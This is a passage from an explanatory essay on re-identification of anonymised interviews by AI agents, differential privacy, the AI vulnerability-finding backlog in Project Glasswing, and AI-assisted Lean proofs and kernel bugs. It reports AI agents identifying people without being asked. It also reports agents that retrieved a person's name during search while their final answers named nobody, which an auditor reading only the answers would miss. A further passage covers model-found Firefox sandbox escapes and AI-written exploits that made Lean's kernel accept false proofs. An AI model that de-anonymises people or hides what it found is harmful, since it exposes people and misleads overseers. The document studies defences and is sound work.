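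Agents sometimes link records without being asked. In another of Ko and colleagues' tests, a user supplied two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of these cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced each model's average identification rate to 7% or less, but the models' task completion rates also fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

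AgentDoxx is the closest match to the Anthropic interviews, and the correct identities are known. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. Human readers could not tell them from real interviews. The five best model configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people, and two of the five used models with downloadable weights. Without web search, three downloadable models identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. On average, a configuration confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, who share film credits with large casts. Everyone in the set had a public presence online, so these figures are weak evidence of the average person's risk.

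Safeguards in the models only partly reduced the danger. When Wen and Li added a privacy instruction, average accuracy on a sample of 143 interviews fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the responses that named nobody, the agent had already retrieved the person's name during its search, which an auditor who read only the final answers would miss.

### A protection that rested on effort

Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mostly make it cheaper to identify people, using clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise. Attackers can therefore work faster and more cheaply, but there is little sign so far that the models can find what people cannot. The evidence is incomplete, because the claim that an investigator would need hours per profile is an estimate. A model may also recognise more people from its training data than any investigator knows of.

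Cheaper identification is enough to defeat this kind of protection. Researchers have long known that people in anonymous records can be identified in principle. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. But most people who posted under a pseudonym were fairly safe, because identifying them took skilled work that was worth paying for only when the target was important.

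If an investigator needed three hours for each of the 338 Hacker News users, the whole set would take about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, or at most $6 for each correct identification. An employer who would never hire an investigator to unmask one anonymous critic might spend that much on every account in a forum. The same redaction no longer makes each attempt cost more than it is worth, which is how it used to protect people.

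Attackers also don't need to choose a victim in advance, because they can run an agent on everyone in the data and keep only its high-confidence answers. For six of Wen and Li's configurations, this filtering raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. A blackmailer can ignore the people the agent failed to identify, but whoever published the data has to protect everyone in it.

Some privacy law also depends on how much effort it takes to identify someone. The EU's main data-protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data. Under the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the EDPB, the board of European data-protection regulators, whether data is anonymous depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2026) explains that the risk of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero, and that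 it may be insignificant when identification would take disproportionate time, cost or effort. A dataset could therefore stop being legally anonymous because AI agents have become cheaper, even though nobody has changed the data. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the EDPB recognises in the draft that agentic AI is likely to cut the time and cost of re-identification. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment as good practice, but does not expect organisations to redo assessments made under its predecessor's 2014 guidance, which are the most likely to have assumed a human attacker.

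### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's skill. It applies to the procedure that produces the published results. The procedure adds random noise, so that any result would be almost as likely if one person's record were missing. Formally, a procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results,

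Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's record can affect the probabilities of published results, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease, a count that one patient can change by at most one. The hospital can achieve ε = 1 by adding random noise from a suitable distribution that shifts the count by about one on average. A published figure of 104 is then plausible whether or not a given patient is included.

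Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a particular person is in the data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the result multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, which at ε = 1 is at most e, or about 2.72. The new odds are at most 2.72 to 99, so the attacker's estimate can rise to at most about 2.7%. The calculation makes no assumption about the attacker's intelligence, computing power or access to other databases, so a better AI model cannot exceed this limit. Auditors can rarely show that no flaw of a given kind remains, but here they can prove it without searching for flaws.

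The guarantee covers only what someone can learn from a person's presence in the data. If a study finds that most miners in a town have lung disease, an attacker can infer that any miner there probably has it, including those who did not take part.

The strength of differential privacy also depends on ε, and the theory doesn't determine which value to choose. At ε = 10, the odds an attacker assigns to a suspicion can grow by a factor of about 22,000, enough to raise its probability from 1% to 99.6%. Ten releases at ε = 1 from the same data guarantee no more privacy than a single release at ε = 10, because the ε values add up. A small ε requires more noise, which can make the figures for a small town useless. An organisation that wants accurate figures may therefore choose a large ε and still truthfully call its data differentially private.

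The proof also applies to a mathematical procedure, which the software may not carry out exactly, so someone still has to audit the code. In 2012, Ilya Mironov showed that the way computers round decimal numbers could let an attacker recover information that the noise was supposed to hide.

Differential privacy is a poor fit for free text because it limits how much the output can depend on any one person. Removing one patient barely changes a hospital's count, but an interview transcript is entirely about one person, so a version that hardly depended on that person would contain almost nothing they said. Tools that rewrite text with differential privacy usually add noise word by word instead.

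### Redaction tested against an AI attacker

Publishers can also use the attackers' tools before they release a text. In adversarial anonymisation, a model tries to infer personal details from the text, then the same model or another rewrites the passages that revealed them. This repeats until the attack fails or the process reaches a set limit. Robin Staab and colleagues developed a version that looks for eight attributes, such as age, occupation and location. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) builds on it with a system called AURA. An agent with web search first works out which further details could identify the particular speaker. AURA then masks the risky passages, drafts several replacements and chooses the one that reveals least.

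Li and colleagues tested these methods on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had already linked to a person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. Three AI models with web search acted as attackers. The last column of the table shows how much a researcher could still learn from the text, measured as the share of links between a speaker's background and their views or habits that a model could recover.

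| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other standard identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with details chosen for each speaker | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

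At ε = 10, differentially private rewriting stopped every attack by destroying the content. Even at that setting, the formal guarantee was very weak, because this ε applies to each word. If the values add up in the usual way, a 1,000-word transcript has a total ε of 10,000, which puts almost no limit on how much an attacker could learn from it.

Masking names, the standard practice for large releases, protected identities least. Wen and Li found the same in 143 interviews, each of which at least one model had identified. After masking, at least one model could still identify 85.3% of them, because a job, a project and a time span can identify someone without a name. Replacing true details with plausible false ones more than halved the models' average accuracy, from 75% to 34%. Some models detected the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. But false details would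 also mislead the researchers the data is meant for.

AURA offers the best compromise in the table, but its protection was measured only against the attackers in the test. Li and colleagues say their results do not establish protection against future models. On Wen and Li's 143 unmasked interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42%, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95%. A redaction that stopped the first model might not have hindered the second. More of the evidence attackers need also appears online over time, for example when a scientist publishes a project that was under review at the time of the interview.

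Publishing only summaries gives attackers less information. Outside researchers who study conversations with Claude through Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, receive descriptions of groups of conversations but not the conversations. This system relies on several layers of filtering and has no formal privacy guarantee. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) attacked a reconstruction of it by planting chats designed to make the summaries reveal a target's illness. The attack extracted the illness in 39% of test cases, compared with 22% for an attacker who guessed from the target's age, gender and one symptom.

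In its appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic calls such planting possible but extremely difficult in practice, partly because it announces the sampling period only after a study. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the summaries it was about to publish, and they identified nobody. This is useful evidence about attackers who have only the published summaries, but the exercise did not test the planting attack.

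Summaries also make the research harder to audit. Claude assigns each conversation to a category, and a badly worded question can make it misclassify many of them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

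## Software security: AI finds flaws faster than people confirm and repair them

Software companies can repair a flaw after release, unlike a hospital that has published badly anonymised records, but they need to do it before an attacker uses the flaw. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began on 7 April 2026, is the largest real test of whether they can. It gave about 50 organisations that build or run important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), after a month the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and several were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The company wrote that progress used to depend on how quickly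 people found flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

### From candidate to installed patch

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and many of which rely on volunteers. A finding starts as a candidate, a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers, who look after its code and then have to write and publish a patch. Maintainers who ask for everything at once get unreviewed reports.

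The table shows how far the findings had progressed by 22 May and by 2 November. The May data come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the November data from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Findings they judged real | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
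| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports included above that skipped outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known patches | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4%) |

On an average day between those dates, Claude produced about 91 candidates, outside firms reviewed 27, and maintainers patched three. The number of reports without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. These rates are approximate because Anthropic later stopped counting duplicate reports.

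By May, reviewers had checked only 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical severity. They judged 90.6% of those 1,752 to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after such a review. Some of the other confirmed findings duplicated known problems, and Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Some maintainers have asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average.

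A published patch protects users only once they install it. The security company Tuskira estimated that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a business running the repaired version, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Businesses often test a patch for two to six weeks before installing it, because a fix can break something that used to work. They may also not know where the flawed code is. In October, one release of curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet, fixed 22 flaws (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Earlier in the year, a large US power company had asked curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and his team to update an old copy of curl on its Windows machines. The team could not help, because another application had installed that copy and only that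 application's maker could safely replace it.

### Disputed counts

The press reported a much lower count of fixes in November. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The ledger had 7,349 entries, or 5,276 without the 1,654 duplicates and the 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn. The 217 fixes are 4.1% of the 5,276 and 0.57% of all candidates. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) put the share of all candidates below 0.5%. The same article said that Anthropic had reported 4,866 findings, almost 13% of the 5,276, but the correct share is 92%. It also called all 5,276 validated, although the ledger includes reports that no outside firm had reviewed.

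The ledger has lagged behind Anthropic's dashboard from the start. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported 27 fixes in the ledger, when the dashboard already cited 88 public advisories. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. In November, Garrity took the ledger's rise from 202 to 217 as evidence that repair had almost stopped, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same two months. Garrity's own list includes 442 CVEs (public identification numbers for known flaws) credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

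Even 629 is a lower bound. Some maintainers repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for the patch and may miss it. The dashboard also omits flaws that a project fixed before Anthropic reported them, and Garrity found 18 of these in September.

But undercounting probably does not explain the whole backlog. In May, Anthropic said most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before publication, but that period has long passed. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, about three-fifths of those 1,596 reports would still have no known patch more than five months later.

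In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data", because Anthropic reported so many flaws and so few patches while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no evidence in the post. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview led two academic benchmarks of exploit-writing, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 close behind on most measures.

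Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. As a partial substitute for disclosure, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short digital fingerprint of the details. When the details come out, anyone can check them against the hash. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

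### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the true positive rate of 94.2% includes duplicates of known flaws, as well as real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. A project that receives a report may assess it differently.

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI findings to open-source projects without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which professional testers checked 97 serious findings. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid.

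On 5 November, the scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to an early count in Garrity's article, the maintainers had rejected 19 of the first 34. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the final tally: five low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that did not describe a bug, and one report whose proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

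So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but 89% were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic and its critics can therefore both cite curl accurately. The project had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, and human reporters were not very accurate either. According to Stenberg, slightly more than 15% of submissions turned out to be vulnerabilities in the years before low-quality AI reports arrived. The cryptography library wolfSSL saw a similar pattern. Of its 74 reports, only two were false, but only five received a CVE, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026).

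A bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it to cause harm, which depends on how people use the program. Many of the AI-written reports that curl receives describe sequences of options that no real application is likely to use. The models also tend to overrate the severity of what they find. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

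Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs on his list. This suggests that most of the flaws are of little use to criminals, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous the model would be if criminals had it. Defenders heard about these flaws first, so the low rate of exploitation could also mean that Anthropic's early disclosure worked.

Maintainers have to read trivial findings to find the serious ones. On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using the new scanner reported a flaw that Stenberg called one of the worst in curl for a long time. If a victim uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could make curl reuse memory it had already released, and in rare conditions could run its own code on the victim's computer. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on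 14 October.

### Why Firefox kept up and curl struggled

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a much better experience, even with far more flaws. In April, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. It fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

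Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested fixes and managed releases, working long days for months. Mozilla had already built a system around an earlier Claude model. It assigns each copy of the model one file to search and makes it produce a test that triggers the suspected bug. The system also removes duplicates and passes the results to Firefox engineers, who helped tune it. When Mythos, a stronger model, became available, Mozilla only had to swap it in.

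Mozilla also saved time on triage because it generally does not try to work out whether an attacker could exploit a bug. If a test shows certain kinds of memory error, engineers rate the bug as serious and fix it. They probably fix some harmless bugs this way, but for a large team that may be less work than arguing about each one.

A company that scans its own code can also decide how fast the findings arrive, and doesn't need to persuade anyone else to fix them. Anthropic gives this as the main reason business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with its Claude Security product, at a time when open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

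Curl's maintainers have to deal with whatever reports strangers send them. Until early 2026, many were what programmers call slop, meaning plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg says that these have practically disappeared since the spring, but that the accurate reports are harder to deal with because there are so many. AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received over a few months in the autumn. Stenberg, who works on curl full-time, wrote that all the key maintainers felt strained and overloaded.

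In July, the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers could rest and work on the features they cared about. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and repair them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. Reports of serious flaws remain private.

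Some of the available help does not address the shortage of people. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company donated $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing and supports joint efforts to repair flaws. Its later fund is $35 million in Claude credits, which pay for use of the model but not for a maintainer's time. Anthropic intends OSS Scanner for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it is least suitable for the projects that are furthest behind.

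### Do flaws run out?

Mozilla argues that the flood of reports will end. Its April article concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Attackers used to have an advantage because an expert could spend months looking for a single bug that automated tools had missed. If a model can find whatever an expert can, the defender can find those bugs too, without months of work. Mozilla had seen no type of flaw that people could find and Mythos could not, and no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. It expects bugs in Firefox to remain within human reach because engineers designed the browser in modules that people can reason about. Anderson's calculation also favours the defender in the end, if the list of flaws is fixed and the search is fast enough.

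Six months later, Firefox still had many flaws. Version 159, released on 27 October, only two weeks after the previous release, fixed 167, of which Mozilla rated 108 high severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Comparisons with older releases need care because Mozilla used to group memory bugs found by its own staff under one CVE and now gives each its own, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). April's total of 423 is a fairer comparison because it already counted bugs individually. Counted that way, the one October release fixed about 40% as many security bugs as Mozilla fixed in all of April, and more than five times as many as in a typical month of 2025.

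OpenAI reported 41 of the 167, all of high severity. Mozilla had been searching the code with Anthropic's models since February. Some of the 41 may have been in new code, but the result suggests that a second searcher still finds serious flaws the first missed.

The history of curl is stronger evidence, because people had examined its code thoroughly. By May, other AI tools had identified 200 to 300 issues, SecurityWeek reports. When Mythos then scanned the code, the maintainers confirmed only one vulnerability, of low severity, and Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing". His *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the result to decades of careful work and warns that curl still had bugs. Four months later, Anthropic's scanner found the serious memory flaw. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, whereas stack.watch's *Curl Haxx Curl*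 lists nine for all of 2025. The May scan was therefore poor evidence that curl was nearly free of flaws.

The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,654 in November. Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it matches another of its own findings, so the increase is almost no evidence of how often independent searchers find the same flaws. Garrity, however, takes it to mean that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. He sees this as another sign that different searchers are finding the same flaws, as one would expect if few remained.

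New code also brings new flaws. In a little more than three weeks in the autumn, curl's developers merged over 300 changes. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as it arrives, which should catch many flaws before release. If it removes old flaws faster than developers add new ones, the total will fall, even if it never reaches zero. Mozilla warns that if AI writes more of the code, programs could become too complex for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding bugs could grow as fast as the tools improve.

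The falling severity of the reports to curl fits Mozilla's view. None of the 45 reports in November was above low severity, although May's scan had looked just as reassuring. A clearer test would be to run the same model repeatedly on unchanged code and see whether it finds less each time.

### AI triage and AI-written patches

If people are the bottleneck, AI could take over more of their work. It already helps with confirmation. Models now often supply a reproducer (a file or short program that triggers the bug), which is the kind of certificate a person can check quickly. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that when a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify it right away. Mozilla's system discards suspected bugs that it cannot reproduce, which largely eliminated the false reports that had made its earlier experiments impractical.

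A reproducer can't show how serious a bug is. To judge that, an engineer has to know which inputs an attacker controls and what the project promises its users, and much of this is not written in the code. OSS Scanner lets maintainers supply some of this information, such as which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. That should reduce the number of trivial reports, although the maintainers who receive the most reports have little time to write such guidance. AI reports also waste time by being long. Stenberg complains that they run to hundreds of lines and are repetitive, and says that people still write better ones.

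AI-written patches have had mixed results. Some that came with curl's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the results, the team still had 11 of the 41 real problems to fix. Anthropic warns in the scanner's terms that a proposed patch may break the program. Someone who accepts patches unread could also introduce a new flaw, as accepting the backwards report to curl would have done.

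Other people's AI tools may help check repairs. Whenever curl announces a fix, researchers have their models search for similar mistakes nearby and for gaps in the fix. Stenberg hopes that handling minor flaws in public will let this scrutiny happen before the release. Attackers can run the same search, and a published patch shows them where to look.

### Removing whole classes of flaws

Projects can also try to prevent many flaws at once. Programs in C and C++ often contain memory errors, such as using memory the program has already released. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. How much such a language would help depends on the program. Use of released memory accounted for 97 of the 167 flaws (58%) in Firefox 159. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 curl flaws confirmed in 2026 (17%).

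Mozilla writes some of Firefox in Rust but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++. AI makes rewriting cheaper. In the autumn, somebody used AI agents to convert curl from C to Rust in about three weeks, and put the cost at $8,600. People would have to review the new version's 340,000 lines, compared with 185,000 in the original, before relying on it. In those three weeks, the curl project made about 200 bug fixes that the copy lacks. Stenberg opposes rewriting curl in any language and prefers to keep improving the existing code.

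Another approach is to design software so that one flaw does little harm. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that cannot freely access the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Researchers had sometimes escaped the sandbox by tampering with JavaScript prototypes, the shared templates from which objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla made the prototypes in the browser's privileged process unchangeable by default, rather than fixing each case separately. Its engineers later saw in the logs of their AI searches that the models had tried this route many times and failed.

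Layers of defence are less reliable if AI is also good at combining flaws. Rocky Giglio, who runs a cloud-security company, warns in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) that a business that repairs only the flaws rated most severe may leave enough minor ones for an attacker to combine. Mythos Preview also found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox, including one through a gap in the code that checks data leaving it.

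Developers can also reduce how much code an attacker can reach. In October, Anthropic argued that hunting for individual flaws never guarantees security, and had Claude look for needlessly exposed code in 25 open-source projects, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. In OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, a stranger could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether the feature was switched on. After the developers changed this, strangers could no longer reach about 20% of the code. A change like this protects users from flaws that developers haven't found yet, including any that attackers are already using. It doesn't protect them from flaws in code that has to stay exposed, and developers may want a proof that the most critical parts of that code are correct.

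## Proof checkers: a small program that checks work no person can read

Testing can find flaws in a critical piece of code, but only a proof can show that no flaws of a certain kind remain. Someone then has to check the proof, and a long one can be too hard for people to verify. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that, after four years, twelve referees said they were 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales decided to have a machine check it. The project ran from 2003 to 2014, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says it took about 20 work-years.

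The result was a formal proof, one that a computer has checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People write formal proofs in software called proof assistants, such as Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

### How the kernel checks a proof

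Lean has two main parts. The larger one, the elaborator, translates what a person or an AI writes, with all its shortcuts, into a long, fully explicit proof. The smaller one, the kernel, checks that proof step by step. Nobody has to trust the elaborator, because if it produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it.

In Lean, every statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, a proof that if *n* is even, then *n* + 2 is even is a function that takes a number *k* with *n* = 2*k* and returns *k* + 1 along with a proof that *n* + 2 = 2(*k* + 1). The kernel reads the function and checks that it always returns the right type of object, much as a compiler rejects a program that tries to multiply a number by a name. This requires no insight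 and almost no search, so the check works the same way whether the proof came from a student or from an AI system far more capable than the person running the kernel.

The reader still has to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on, and the statement of the theorem, which together make up the trusted base. An error in the kernel is serious because it could let an author prove a contradiction, which Lean users call a proof of False, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Mistakes are more likely in the kernel's code than in the logic behind Lean, which is probably sound. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who translated a version of that logic into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets, so a contradiction in that version would also be a contradiction in the set theory.

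In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that formally proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so people did it only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI has made formal proof much cheaper. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and according to Hales, the project generated its 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

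### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter in which Alpöge describes guiding the work towards a promising approach, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He published 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

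They could be so quick because they did not have to follow the argument. Eight days earlier, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such claim: whether the Lean statement matches the theorem people have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

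The statement was easy to check in this case. Mathlib already contained a one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had not written.

Compiling the code was harder because there was so much of it. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and that all 175,187 modules passed without errors. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes the checks that Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented, including a rebuild on a machine with no network connection that exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file.

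A tool called comparator then confirmed that the theorem in the code matched the reference statement. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an author who can add an axiom can assume the result.

To guard against a bug in Lean, the communities ran several kernels written by different people. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes with 80 threads, Xataka reports. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. All the kernels worked from an exported file that contained the explicit proof but none of the original source code, which might have interfered with the checker. As of 22 November, the official kernel had accepted each module separately but was still checking the complete export.

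Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero", according to Xataka. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, also thought the proof was almost certainly correct, but pointed out no human understood it yet. Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly.

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper could not certify a program that opens the safe only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Before November, no gatekeeper could have certified a similar program that looks for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. Now a gatekeeper can, using evidence that it would never have found and that nobody has read in full.

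### The bugs of summer 2026

The same checks would have deserved less trust four months earlier, because AI was helping people find bugs in the kernel. Lean code can include metaprograms, which construct proofs and run on the computer of whoever compiles the code. Lean's release notes for 22 July 2026 describe a bug, found by Patrick Hulin with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that let a malicious metaprogram make the kernel accept a proof of False. But the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already bypass the kernel's checks in cruder ways, and anyone who used comparator was safe.

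The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, which contained none of the placeholders that authors use for missing steps. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The Lean team had a fix ready one hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

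The bug was in how the kernel handles new data types. An author can define a tree, for example, as a node with a list of smaller trees attached. To check a nested definition like this, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, a special version of "list" for use with trees, and checks that. Some types take a parameter that their contents never mention. The auxiliary type left out any such parameter, so the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for it. An author could therefore supply an expression that broke Lean's rules and use it to derive a contradiction.

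Lean's elaborator does check these parameters, so ordinary users would not have run into the problem. An author had to use a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura disagreed, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel itself has to reject bad definitions, wherever they come from.

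OpenAI then helped the Lean team to look for more bugs. Daniel Selsam, who works there, used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several other mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean's release notes for 14 September 2026 describe three further ways to prove False, which Selsam reported using OpenAI's internal models:

- The kernel has a test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never wrongly answers yes, but it sometimes misses an equality. To save time, the kernel combined earlier answers, so its verdict on a pair of expressions could depend on which other pairs it had already compared. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for this.
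- Another test checks whether an expression is a proposition. When the kernel could not fully work out an expression's type, the test answered "no" when it should have rejected the expression.
- Lean counts how many references there are to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push the counter past its maximum, corrupt the memory and turn the corruption into a proof of False.

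These were all mistakes in the code, not in Lean's logic, and each needed a deliberately constructed input. In practice they matter to someone checking a proof from an untrusted source, such as a person checking the work of a stronger AI.

The Lean team repaired these bugs faster than the flaws that AI found in curl were repaired. Lean's kernel is small, its code is public, and the organisation that maintains it wanted the reports. Anderson suggested making the security-critical part of a system small enough for people to find all its bugs, and a kernel comes closer to that than a browser does. Even so, Lean's kernel was evidently not small enough for people to find these bugs before AI did.

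### Several kernels, and one proof that fools them

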